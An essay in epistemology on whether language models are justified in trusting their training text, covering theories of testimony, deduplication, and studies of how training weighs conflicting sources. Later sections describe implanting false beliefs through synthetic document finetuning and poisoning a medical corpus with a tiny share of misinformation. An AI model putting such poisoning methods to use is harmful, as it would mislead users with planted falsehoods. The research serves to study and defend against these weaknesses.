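Graham holds that a person is entitled to a belief if it comes from a process that is working normally and whose function is to form true beliefs reliably. A thing's function is the effect of its earlier instances that explains why later ones exist. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is their function. Those hearts also made a noise just as regularly, but making noise is not their function because it does not explain why there are hearts. A way of forming beliefs that arose by a chance mutation would have no function, so it would not give the believer this kind of entitlement even if its results were mostly true. Graham argues that understanding and filtering what people say does have the right function, because people kept listening to one another only as long as it gave them true beliefs often enough.

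Pretraining keeps the changes to the weights that improve prediction. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) therefore concludes that the function of a purely pretrained model is to predict the next token. A thought experiment in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) supports this conclusion. If developers trained a model on a sophisticated artificial language whose words refer to nothing, it would probably learn to predict that language very well, so success at prediction does not require a connection with the world.

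A defender of the model can reply that one thing may have several functions, as a heart pumps blood and thereby helps nourish the body. Perhaps some part of the network stores true dates, and training preserved it because true dates usually improve prediction. The artificial language does not rule this out, since functions depend on actual history and the actual corpus is about the world. But predicting the date that writers give lowers the loss whether or not that date is right. If they had all written 1712, training would have kept the same mechanism for storing 1712. The truth of 1703 helps explain why the writers agree, but in training it is like the noise of the heart, which regularly accompanies the useful effect. On this reading, a base model has no entitlement to the dates it has learned, even though many of them are correct.

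Selection can also act on whole models. If a developer trains several models and reuses the recipe of the one that answers factual questions best, true answers partly explain why later models take the form they do. Graham allows for artificial and cultural selection as well as natural selection, so this history might give even a base model some truth-related function. That function would be weak, because factual tests cover a tiny part of the subjects in the corpus.

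Post-training makes a stronger case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported that post-training GPT-3 on human examples and rankings produced more truthful models, called InstructGPT. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* points out that raters reject an answer because of what it means, which pretraining never does. If raters reject answers because they are false, then truth explains which ways of answering survive, as Graham's account requires.

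Critics doubt that fine-tuning changes much. Shanahan argued that a fine-tuned model is still a model of how words are distributed, only slightly skewed towards words that raters approve of. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* objects that pretraining had already produced most of the ability that makes current models impressive. Graham's theory contains an answer to the second objection. Feathers acquired new functions over time, and a mechanism that pretraining built for prediction could likewise acquire the function of giving true answers if later training preserves it because it gives them.

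A lot then depends on what raters reward. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion and had presumably stored far more facts, so they were evidently rewarding much besides knowledge. Training against checked answers would give a model a better claim to entitlement. That claim could extend to facts the model learned earlier, because Graham's account covers processes that sustain beliefs as well as those that form them. But if nobody checked any founding dates, the claim extends to the model's date for Saint Petersburg only if the checks helped to preserve the mechanism that produces it.

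### The charge of gullibility

Critics of default trust say that it permits belief in almost anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two of their examples. In Elizabeth Fricker's, a reader finds an anonymous blogger's claim on an arbitrary website. In Jennifer Lackey's, someone sees aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, which records that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The reader has no evidence against either report, but believing them seems irrational.

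Anti-reductionists can reply that adult readers do have grounds for doubt in these cases. Most know that anyone can write anything on a blog. The notebook is harder for Burge to explain because his argument, as Graham remarks, applies to Martians as much as to people. But his theory suggests that a hearer can presume conditions are normal, roughly like those in which humans evolved and learned to speak, only if she has no reason to think otherwise. Watching aliens drop a notebook gives her a strong reason. She can't tell whether the text is a diary or a joke, or even whether its words mean what they mean in English.

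Neither reply works for a model in early training, because it knows nothing yet about blogs or aliens. Burge's idea of normal conditions also counts against the model. If a person unknowingly moves to a town full of liars, she keeps her entitlement to believe the townspeople, because her ability to learn from speech developed among honest people. A model's abilities develop only in training, so if its corpus is full of falsehoods, a defender cannot appeal to earlier, better conditions.

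In response, some anti-reductionists, including Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, require a hearer to be sensitive to signs of unreliability, so that she would notice any that were there. Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, retells Goldberg's case of Polyanna, who never suspects anyone of lying or being mistaken. Like the infatuated Quinn, she would believe a true report just as readily if there were good reason to doubt it, so Goldberg concludes that her belief is unjustified. The monitoring Goldberg describes can be unconscious, such as constantly checking new reports against what the hearer already believes.

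Pretraining contains no such check. For the token that comes next in a document, the slope of the loss with respect to the network's score for that token is

∂L/∂s = p − 1

where *s* is the score and *p* the probability that the network gave the token. Suppose that a model already gives 1703 a probability of 0.95 and 1712 a probability of 0.05. A page with the expected date produces a slope of −0.05, and a page with the wrong one produces −0.95, a push 19 times as strong. A person who had read 1703 all her life would be suspicious of the second page, whereas the training algorithm adjusts the network more because the date is unexpected. What protects the model is the number of other pages that push it back. Whether a trained network also learns to discount unreliable kinds of source is a matter for experiment.

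Herbert questions whether reliability requires monitoring. Social norms keep most people honest most of the time, so someone who believed everything would usually be right. Graham adds that people are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's manner, and he doubts that a hearer has to try, though he does require her to respond to reasons for doubt that she already has. These arguments support a model's default trust where most of its documents are accurate. If 95% of the pages that give a founding date give the right one, blind trust is right 95% of the time. The arguments do not support trusting claims about a quack remedy if most of the pages that mention it were written to sell it.

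### Filters that might do the monitoring

Perhaps the people who assemble a corpus could do the monitoring for the model. Goldberg's work makes this idea more plausible. According to Adler's review of *Anti-Individualism*, Goldberg's main thesis is that testimonial knowledge requires, among other things, anti-individualism about justification, which is roughly the view that whether a hearer's belief is justified depends partly on other people. Goldberg has argued that the adults who look after small children do much of the monitoring for them, by influencing whom they listen to and correcting what they pick up.

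The comparison holds only if the filterers respond to signs of unreliability. Suppose a hotel changes the founding date on its website from 1703 to 1712. A parent who knew the date would notice, but Dolma's filters would let the page through because they do not test for truth. People could not read everything instead, because Dolma has about 3.7 billion web documents. Reading one a minute, day and night, would take one person about 7,100 years.

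A developer comes closer to real monitoring by excluding sites known for fabrication or by training on an encyclopedia several times over. A crude rule for excluding sites may also remove careful writers. With the encyclopedia, the editors did most of the checking. This is reliance on a community in Goldberg's sense, but it covers only what the editors checked.

Deleting a bad page also leaves the model with no record that anyone judged it to be bad. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested an alternative called conditional training. A separate model scores the text by how well it fits human preferences, and the language model learns which text goes with which score. Models trained this way satisfied those preferences much better than models given ordinary pretraining and then fine-tuned with feedback. Scoring text for accuracy instead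 would still require somebody to know which pages were wrong, but a model could then learn the date 1712 as one found in poor sources, much as a child learns from her parents that her uncle exaggerates.

The part of the community that counts must also have a limit. Reynolds warns that including all the surrounding human practice would credit every deployed model with the resources of human science. On Reynolds's view the boundary is causal, and information outside it cannot correct the model's output. A historian in Saint Petersburg may know that the hotel's page is wrong, but her knowledge cannot correct the model unless it affects the corpus, the training or the answer.

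Fricker's hybrid view exempts young children from needing positive reasons to trust what they are told, and it might likewise excuse the model from monitoring its sources. Pretraining looks like a period of development, since the network begins with random weights and no facts to check a page against. But a child gradually takes over responsibility for what she believes, including what she learned before she could judge it. At ten she may discover that her father was wrong about one date and wonder about the others. Pretraining has no such transition, because the same formula applies to the first page and the last. A model is also hard to treat as a child once its developers have released it and people rely on its answers. By Fricker's standard for adults, it would then need positive reasons to trust what it learned from its corpus.

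## Whether a model can have reasons to trust its corpus

Reductionists hold that the positive reasons that justify trust must not rest on testimony. A person can partly meet this demand, because she can look at some of the things people tell her about. A model trained only on text can hardly meet it at all, because it has almost nothing to check a document against except other documents.

### Checking documents against documents

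*Testimony as a Natural Kind* (2008) presents Hume's argument as a generalization from matches that "we" have observed between reports and facts. C. A. J. Coady objected to the word "we" because, although people have collectively checked many reports, each of us knows about most of those checks only from others. *Is Hume really a reductivist?* (2002) replies that Coady misread Hume, who had no theory of testimony. But the objection still applies to anyone who does argue this way.

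Shogenji (2006), in *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs*, calls the problem "circular-or-scarce". A hearer who counts checks she has only heard about is using testimony to support testimony, but she has too few checks of her own to rely on those alone. Coady points out that many of us have never seen a baby born or examined the circulation of the blood.

A text-only model has no evidence from outside its corpus with which to check what the corpus says. It can compare an encyclopedia's date for the founding of Saint Petersburg with the dates in a history book and a guidebook, but all three are part of the corpus. Some reductionists appeal instead to general knowledge of human nature, such as the fact that liars damage their reputations, but the model learned that from its corpus too.

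Shogenji defends reductionism by arguing that a hearer can test testimony indirectly. Suppose she hears that it is snowing in Maine, and then sees a train from the north with snow on its roof. She knows only from other people that such trains come from Maine, which seems to make the test circular. Shogenji's solution is to treat the credibility of testimony as part of what she is testing. Let C be the hypothesis that testimony is generally credible, T all the reports she has heard (including the one about trains), and N her observation of the snow. By the rules of probability,

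if P(N | C, T) > P(N | T), then P(C | N, T) > P(C | T)

If the credibility of testimony would make a snowy roof more likely, then seeing one makes it more likely that testimony is credible. The hearer assumes only that people made the reports, not that they were right. Ordinary life provides a huge number of these small tests. But each test ends with something the hearer sees for herself, while a text-only model has only another document that describes the roof.

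Shogenji also argues that anyone who understands a language already has evidence that its speakers are mostly truthful. A learner works out that the French word "amer" means bitter by noticing that people use it when they taste things she finds bitter. If they used it at random, she would never learn it. A text-only model learns how "bitter" is used without tasting anything, so its fluency is not evidence that the writers were truthful. *Review of Coady, C.A. J. Testimony* describes hypothetical brains in vats, wired from birth to the same simulated world. They could teach one another a language and sincerely report fruit on a nearby tree, and their reports would agree even though there was no tree.

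Local reductionism does not have to defend testimony as a whole, which is an advantage with a corpus that mixes encyclopedias with shop listings. But nearly every page comes from a stranger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel and seems justified in believing the answer, though she knows almost nothing about him. Some local reductionists reply that the context gives her reasons to believe him. Web pages have context too, such as an address, a style and a list of references, and training may teach a model to prefer some kinds of source. But a text-only model can only learn what those clues indicate from more text.

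A model can at least use logic and arithmetic, which are not testimony. If a guidebook says that a city was founded in 1703 and celebrated its 300th anniversary in 2012, at least one claim must be wrong. Such checks give a model reasons to distrust some documents but much weaker reasons to trust the rest, because invented text can also be consistent, as in a carefully written novel.

### When agreement is evidence

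Thousands of pages agree on 1703, which looks like a reason to believe them. The strength of that reason depends on how the pages came to agree.

Suppose the odds that Peter was present when work on the fortress began are even before any source reports, and each source answers such yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time. Each independent "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, so three of them raise the odds to about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%. If the second and third sources merely copied the first, the probability stays at 70%.

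| Reports of "yes" | How they are related | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| One | | 70% |
| Three | Independent | 93% |
| Three | Two copy the first whatever it says | 70% |
| Two | The second writer repeats 90% of true reports and 60% of false ones | 78% |

Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose 101 years are equally likely, and each source names the right one only 30% of the time and otherwise picks another at random. One report of 1703 makes that year 30% likely, but two independent reports make it 95% likely, because two mistaken sources would seldom pick the same year. Real errors are rarely so scattered. People who have never met may give the same wrong date because it belongs to a more famous event.

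Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked out when a second opinion adds nothing. In his example, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand followers are no better as evidence than the guru alone. The same holds for a less devoted follower, who may repeat only 40% of what the guru says. What matters is the ratio

P(Y agrees | X says it and it is true) / P(Y agrees | X says it and it is false)

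where X is the first source and Y the second. If the ratio is 1, Y's agreement is worthless as additional evidence. If Y is more likely to repeat true claims than false ones, the ratio is above 1 and the agreement counts for something, even though Y got the claim from X. The last row of the table has a ratio of 1.5. Goldman concludes that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent of one another.

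Zach Barnett proposes a related test, by which agreement that one could have predicted with certainty counts as only one opinion. A hundred websites that automatically mirror an encyclopedia would therefore count once. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is always true, and thinks its failure matters for how we should treat rumours. There is a case for taking some copying seriously, because if people tend to repeat sources that have served them well, the number of copies is a sign of the original's quality.

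Philosophers have asked the same question about whole systems of belief. Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. An obvious objection is that beliefs can fit together perfectly and still have no connection to reality. C. I. Lewis replied in 1946 that when unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, the most likely explanation is that it is true, but he added that each witness must have some credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour thought that independence was enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, by Erik Olsson, explains why Lewis was right if independence means that only the fact itself links the reports. A report that does not change the probability of a claim multiplies its odds by 1, so adding more such reports leaves the odds the same. Agreement therefore increases credibility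 only when the individual reports already have some. Michael Huemer, who gave an early version of this proof, later questioned how it defines independence and lack of individual credibility. Olsson answers that both definitions are standard in probability theory.

A model would therefore need some reason to think that its sources are independent and that each is at least slightly reliable. Text can help it judge independence, because identical wording, or the same odd misprint on two pages, suggests copying whether or not the pages are true. Reliability is harder to judge. If writers who seem to have had no contact agree far more often than chance would predict, their agreement probably has a common cause, but a text-only model cannot check outside the corpus whether that cause is the facts or a shared misconception.

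### Copied pages and organized errors

Much of the web is copied. The training text for K2-V2, an openly documented language model, combines 99 snapshots of the web with selected other sources. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that about 17% of the documents were exact duplicates, and that removing them left 40.21 billion. The developers then grouped nearly identical documents and kept one from each group.

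If developers leave the copies in, three copies of a page push the weights towards its claims three times, although by Goldman's reasoning the second and third add no evidence. *Merlin* (2026) cites a finding that near-copies contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorization as exact ones. Removing duplicates brings the number of documents making a claim closer to the number of separate sources, but the usual methods compare wording, so a press release that 50 journalists rewrote in their own words can still count as 50 reports.

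However, keeping exactly one copy of a repeated passage is not always best for the model. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that models averaged 51.5 on eight benchmarks after standard removal of duplicate documents, and 52.9 when the number of copies kept depended on how long a passage was and how often it recurred. The difference is small, but it suggests repetition carries some useful information.

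*FineWeb2* (2025) may help explain why. Its developers kept one page from each group of near-copies in a multilingual web corpus and recorded the group's size. In most of the languages they checked, their quality filters rejected an unusually large share of the pages with no copies and of the pages with the most copies. They then repeated pages from the group sizes that did best under the filters, up to ten times, and the resulting models performed better. This fits the idea that people often copy things worth copying, while automated copying produces the extremes. But the filters assessed form, so the pattern does not show that moderately copied pages are more accurate.

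In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested more directly whether training favours truth when sources conflict. He trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one corpus and all followed a single false rule in another. He then measured how much probability the model gave the correct solution compared with all the wrong ones that the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its corpus would give the correct solution 50%.

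With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%. With the consistent false rule, it gave the correct solution 49%, so it showed no preference for the truth. Larger models of up to about three billion parameters showed the same contrast. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model preferred it in 72% of comparisons, and when it supplied 80%, in 90%. Models also did not correct consistent substitutions in Wikipedia paragraphs, such as Japan for France throughout. They did slightly prefer the truth to one false rule of a different design, and Krestnikov could not explain why.

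These models are tiny by current standards, so the percentages may not hold for commercial systems. The pattern is still what we would expect from Lewis's argument. Independent mistakes differ from one another, so only the truth is shared by many sources, but mistakes with a common origin agree as well as the truth does. If a corpus contained one well-organized false history of Saint Petersburg, agreement within the corpus would not protect a model from learning it.

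### Pictures, programs and proofs

Many current models also train on images, and some on recordings or sensor readings. A photograph of the fortress is evidence that it has a spire even if nobody wrote that down, but a photograph of a plaque with the date 1703 is still testimony, because somebody wrote the plaque.

On Shogenji's argument, labelled images can be evidence that testimony is reliable, even though the labels are testimony too. Suppose that many texts put the fortress on an island, and a satellite image labelled "Saint Petersburg" shows it there. The image tests the label along with the texts. If labels and texts were generally unreliable, they would seldom fit the image so well. A model with enough images could in principle have non-circular evidence that people usually describe visible things correctly. The evidence is weaker where an editor chose a picture because it fitted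 the article, since we would then expect the two to match.

Reynolds expects images to help with recognizing objects but not, in general, with calibrated measurement or with finding out what happens when someone intervenes. Images don't guarantee accuracy even about visible things, since models sometimes describe objects that are not in the picture. For a reductionist, searching the web and checking whether several sampled answers agree add less than images do, because a search normally brings in more testimony and the samples all come from the same weights.

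A model can also check what it has read by running code. It may read in a manual that a function sorts a list in ascending order, write a program that relies on this, and find that the program fails. The failure is evidence that does not depend on anyone's report. Proof checkers provide the same kind of evidence in mathematics and logic, where no observation of the world is needed. These checks work only if they do not share the errors they are meant to catch. Reynolds measures this by how often a checker repeats the mistake when the model is wrong. If a model misreads the manual and then writes both the program and its tests, the tests may pass because they contain the same misreading.

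Together, these methods cover software, mathematics, calculation and some of the visible world, but they do not directly cover who founded a city, what a treaty said or why a war began.

A source's accuracy in one area can support trust in what it says about another. Goldman explains how a layperson can assess an expert whose subject she does not understand. She cannot now work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer whose earlier predictions came true has earned some trust on questions nobody else can check. A model that can run astronomical calculations could assess old chronicles in a similar way. If a chronicler's eclipse dates match the calculated ones, the model has a reason to trust the chronicler's other dates, including those for the founding of towns.

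Without such a link, the inference is poor. Elizabeth Fricker argues that testimony is too varied for its reliability in one area to tell us about the rest. On programming forums, for example, readers run the suggested code and complain if it fails, so many errors come to light quickly. Readers can't test a claim about 1703 in this way. A model that found 95% of programming answers correct would therefore have little reason to expect the same of pages about Russian history.

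Most epistemologists also require a person to hold a belief *because of* the evidence for it, and not just to possess that evidence. Shogenji thinks ordinary hearers meet this requirement, since the experiences that taught them the language also support trusting its speakers. A model pretrained on text learns a founding date whether or not images match their captions or programs run, so a date it produces directly from its weights usually doesn't depend on such evidence. The model might later consult that evidence while reasoning about a source, and its trust in the source could then depend on it.

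### Reasons held by developers

Developers test their models on thousands of questions before release. Suppose one of these tests shows that a model gets 96% of founding dates right. The developers then have a good reason to trust its next answer about a founding date, but the model may not have access to the result.

For many subjects, even the developers' reason depends on testimony. To mark a date the model gives for Saint Petersburg, they compare it with a key, and whoever wrote the key looked the date up. The test shows that the model agrees with reference works, so Coady's circle applies to the developers too. They are better placed than the model because they can test some reference works by observation, in the way Shogenji describes. Tests on code and proofs avoid the problem, as do tests on forecasts of events that the testers later observe.

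Under Shogenji's version of reductionism, the developers' reasons do not count for the model. He allows a hearer to use any valid inference, even one she could not make herself, but the evidence must come from her own perception and memory. He also holds that whether her trust is justifiable depends only on her own cognitive states. If developers test one of two identical copies of a model, the test changes what they know but nothing inside either copy. On his view, the two copies are therefore equally justified or unjustified in trusting the corpus, whatever the score.

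A reductionist could drop this restriction and let other people's reasons count. A small child's parents may know that her teacher is reliable when she does not, and perhaps their knowledge helps to justify her belief. But this would defeat much of the purpose of reductionism. Reductionists demanded reasons in order to rule out gullible hearers, and a hearer who would believe anything is still gullible even if someone else has checked the source. The child is protected because her parents would step in if the teacher proved unreliable. Developers can likewise step in by retraining a model that fails a test, but recording its score gives no such protection unless they would act on it.

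Developers could also tell the model its score, either in its training text or in its instructions. The model would then have a reason of its own, but a testimonial one that depends on trusting the developers. Users who read a published score are in the same position, and they should consider who published it. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs in which 38% of the papers with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. Developers have a similar interest in how their models score.

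Lackey's hybrid view requires only that a hearer have enough reason for it not to be irrational to rely on a reliable speaker. A model that has trained on images and run a lot of code might meet this standard for claims about software and visible things. To trust the date 1703, it would still need some evidence that the people who recorded it were reliable, such as the chronicler's records of eclipses.

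## How training weighs reliable and unreliable sources

A model may have no independent reason to trust the people who recorded that Peter the Great founded Saint Petersburg in 1703. Training could still give their pages more influence than a hotel's web page that gets the date wrong. We can start to check whether it does by working out what a model would learn if every page counted equally.

### What the loss rewards when pages disagree

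Suppose that 70 of every 100 otherwise similar passages give 1703 and 30 give 1712. If the model gives 1703 a probability of *q* and 1712 the rest, its average loss on the year is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), so q = 0.7. The loss is about 0.61 there, 0.69 if the model gives both years a probability of 0.5, and 1.39 if it gives 1703 a probability of 0.99. The last loss is high because every passage with 1712 adds a large penalty. A model that minimizes the loss therefore reproduces the proportions in its corpus, which is known as frequency matching.

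Users may not see these proportions. A chatbot that outputs its most probable answer would give 1703 every time, as it would if all the passages had agreed. One that picks answers at random according to their probabilities would give 1712 in about three conversations out of ten.

Frequency matching can look like a preference for the truth. Suppose half of the pages give the right year and the other half divide evenly among ten wrong ones. A model that only matches frequencies gives the right year a probability of 50% and each wrong year 5%, so the right year is ten times as likely as any one wrong year. Krestnikov shows how much this can distort a measurement. One model favoured correct solutions over the wrong solutions in its corpus in 87% of pairs, but gave correct solutions only 59% of the probability when he counted every possible random error.

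How often a fact appears also affects whether a model can recall it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared how often facts appeared with whether the model recalled them correctly at ten points in pretraining. A roughly linear relation formed between training steps 5,000 and 30,000 and then became clearer.

The 70% calculation assumes that the passages are otherwise similar. If encyclopedias give 1703 and hotel pages give 1712, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 1703 in an encyclopedia and 1712 on a hotel page. A user's question resembles neither, and the loss doesn't determine how the model should answer it, because the loss only scores predictions of training text. Better sources might then have more influence than their share of the passages. If they supplied only 30% of the passages, each of those passages would need more than 2.3 times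 the weight of a passage on the other side for the model to favor their date.

### Learning which label to rely on

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested whether a source's past reliability changes how much a model learns from it. The researchers used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and gave famous people random strings of letters as aliases. Short "definitions", each made up of a tag, an alias and a name, then linked the aliases to the people, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tags were also random strings, so nothing in the model's earlier training indicated what they meant.

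In the first stage of training, the model saw definitions of aliases together with questions and answers about them. Definitions with one tag always matched the answers, so if one linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answers described "xyz" as a queen. Definitions with the other tag never matched, so if one linked "abc" to Socrates, the answers about "abc" were false of Socrates. The full dataset covered 4,000 people, with six questions about each.

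The second stage contained only new definitions of new aliases, with no answers to confirm or contradict them. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked about these aliases, the model answered more accurately if the definition had the reliable tag. The effect was small but consistent across 20 runs. The model had predicted both kinds of definition equally well during training, so the difference was in how much it used them afterwards. This is some evidence that a network can learn to predict a sentence without relying on it.

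The gap depended on how informative the tags were. When each tag was right half the time, the model treated them the same. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the other only 5%, the model relied more on the reliable tag's false definitions than on the unreliable tag's true ones, even though it had trained on answers that contradicted those false definitions.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues included new definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on these definitions than on those with the reliable tag. This is hard to explain because no theory of testimony implies that a good record should lower a source's credit, although an anti-reductionist might expect an unknown source to do better than a discredited one. The result may come from training in two stages, since the model relied more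 on definitions with the reliable tag when the researchers combined both stages into one.

They also offer a partial explanation of the main effect. The weight updates from reliable-tag definitions were more similar in direction to the updates from the matching answers than those from unreliable-tag definitions were, so learning a reliable-tag definition would also improve the answers. They do not know what causes this alignment, and they tested only artificial data. The effect also depended on word order, appearing in the name test only when the person's name came last.

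### Formal style and agreement with the majority

Web pages seldom carry a tag showing how reliable they are, but they do have a style. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-2-7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting life stories, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects of study and employers. Each story appeared in five texts, and the two stories were written in different styles. Because both stories appeared equally often, a model unaffected by style should favour each about half the time.

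| Styles in conflict | How often the model favoured the story in the first style |
|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% |
| Correct against poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media against novel | 50.2% |

Each percentage is the share of test statements on which one story received the higher probability, by any margin. The percentages also combine kinds of fact with very different results. The newspaper's version received the higher probability 80% of the time for birth dates, but only 55% for employers. Writing the test statements like fiction did not help the novels, since the newspapers' version still received the higher probability in 64.8% of comparisons.

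Li and colleagues proposed that a model favours a style if texts in that style usually agree with the rest of its training data. To test this, they made up two groups of newspapers and gave each person two conflicting biographies, one from each group, that began with "According to" and a newspaper's name. For some people, they also added neutral biographies and varied how often these supported each group. The model favoured neither group when support was equal, but otherwise favoured the group with more support, even about people who had no neutral biographies. It showed the same preference when the only cue was whether a newspaper's volume number was above or below 1,000.

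Li and colleagues then tried to undo the preference for newspaper style. It fell to nearly 50% when the newspapers' and novels' versions had equal numbers of supporting texts, and it reversed when the novels' version had nine for every one supporting the newspapers' version. Agreement with the majority was therefore enough to create, remove or reverse a preference in this later training. It probably also helps explain how the preference arose in pretraining, but they did not run a pretraining experiment to confirm this.

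### Implanting false claims

Researchers can also study what makes a model adopt a claim by using synthetic document finetuning. They generate many documents that support the claim and train an existing model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each claim, a language model wrote news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents set in a world where the claim was true. The training mix contained 40,000 of these documents, about 500 tokens each, and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

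The claims varied in plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training text contains little or nothing, so the model had no earlier information to contradict them. Others were false claims about earlier events, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to a rival tour in 2022. Some were subtle technical claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. Egregious claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

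Slocum and colleagues wanted to know whether the model would do more than repeat these claims. They measured what they call *belief depth*, which has three parts:

- **Generality**: the model uses the claim in related tasks. If it has learned that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, for example, it should use that temperature in code for a smart oven.
- **Robustness**: it keeps to the claim when told that its training included a falsehood, or when another model argues against it over four turns.
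- **Internal representation**: probes classify the claim as they classify true statements the model already knew.

Most of the implanted claims did well on all three measures, but the egregiously false ones were brittle. For example, the model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a passage that stated it. Longer reasoning made little difference in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering. It rarely abandoned a false claim partway through its reasoning, even when instructed to question what it knew.

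Slocum and colleagues then varied the apparent credibility of the documents. One version cited well-known people and institutions, another cited invented ones, and a third cited none. The model took up the claims about equally well from all three. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened uptake on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

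Other features had larger effects. The researchers started with poor documents, some with unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and improved one feature at a time. The model learned a claim much better when the documents fit the same underlying story and when they stated the claim directly. Making the documents more realistic mattered much less.

Plausibility also mattered. The probability the model assigned to a false claim before training accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures, and it predicted success better than the model's own rating of the claim's plausibility.

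### Why the results differ

The source of a claim affected learning in the experiments by Krasheninnikov and Li but made no clear difference in the one by Slocum. Much of the disagreement probably comes from what competed with the claim in each experiment. Li and colleagues used five texts for each of two competing stories, so a slight advantage could decide which one the model favored. In Slocum's experiment, all 40,000 documents supported the same claim, which competed only with what the model had learned earlier. Since 2,000 to 10,000 documents were usually enough to implant a claim, so much repetition could have hidden any advantage from a famous name.

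The cues also differed in what they predicted. Krasheninnikov's reliable tag always marked accurate text in the main experiment, and Li's invented newspapers gained influence when other texts supported them. Slocum's documents gave the model no such evidence that the institutions they cited were accurate. Pretraining might have, but a famous institution's name is probably a poor guide to accuracy on the web, where a hoax can cite NASA as easily as a careful report can. Spelling and style may be better evidence of who wrote a page.

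Agreement helps to explain all the findings. Consistent documents agree with one another, and a plausible claim agrees with what the model has already learned. A style or label gains influence when texts that carry it tend to agree with other texts. On this account, training responds directly to agreement, and to a source only to the extent that it predicts agreement. Model size cannot explain why Slocum's result differs. Krasheninnikov and Li both found stronger source effects in larger models, and Slocum's model was by far the largest. A direct test would first show a large model how accurate different institutions are, then train it on equal numbers of conflicting documents that differ only in the institutions they cite.

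If the account is right, a source can lose influence by being better informed than the rest. Suppose most pages repeat a misconception about Peter the Great and one careful reference work corrects it. Its disagreement with the majority would count against it on this subject, although its record elsewhere might compensate. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly worry that widespread conspiracy theories or misunderstandings could provide support that looks consistent.

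### Small amounts of medical misinformation

Most of the text on a subject can be a very small part of the whole corpus. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a public training corpus, by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. A later review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers on prompts designed to elicit them.

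Frequency matching makes this less surprising. In a corpus the size of Dolma, 0.001% is about 30 million tokens, or 60,000 pages of 500 tokens each. Those pages would have little effect if they were spread across every subject, but if they all concerned a few rarely discussed drugs, they could outnumber the accurate pages about those drugs. Thousands of pages give the founding date of Saint Petersburg, so an attacker would need far more text to change the date a model learns.

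The corrupted models matched uncorrupted ones on standard medical benchmarks, so good test results give developers less reason to trust a model. They can infer little from a score of 96% about a subject the test questions do not cover, particularly if someone has targeted that subject with misleading text.

Alber and colleagues also compared models' answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. The check caught 91.9% of harmful content, but its overall score implies that about one in five of its warnings was a false alarm. The graph also comes from testimony, but people selected what went into it, and flooding the web with copies of a false claim does not change it.

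### Sources side by side in a prompt

A chatbot that searches the web can have several named sources in its prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open models respond when sources conflict. They gave each model two tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or organization, and measured how its answer shifted when they added a source name to each table. The sources were invented too, so a model could not rely on what it had learned about a particular newspaper.

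All 13 models preferred information with a named source to information without one. Overall, government agencies ranked first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual.

Repetition reversed this preference. Schuster and colleagues compared one table from a government agency with conflicting information from social media, which they presented in three ways:

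| How the social media information appeared | Average shift from the original preference | Which side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 34 points | Social media |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30 points | Social media |
| One table naming two users | 6 points | Government |

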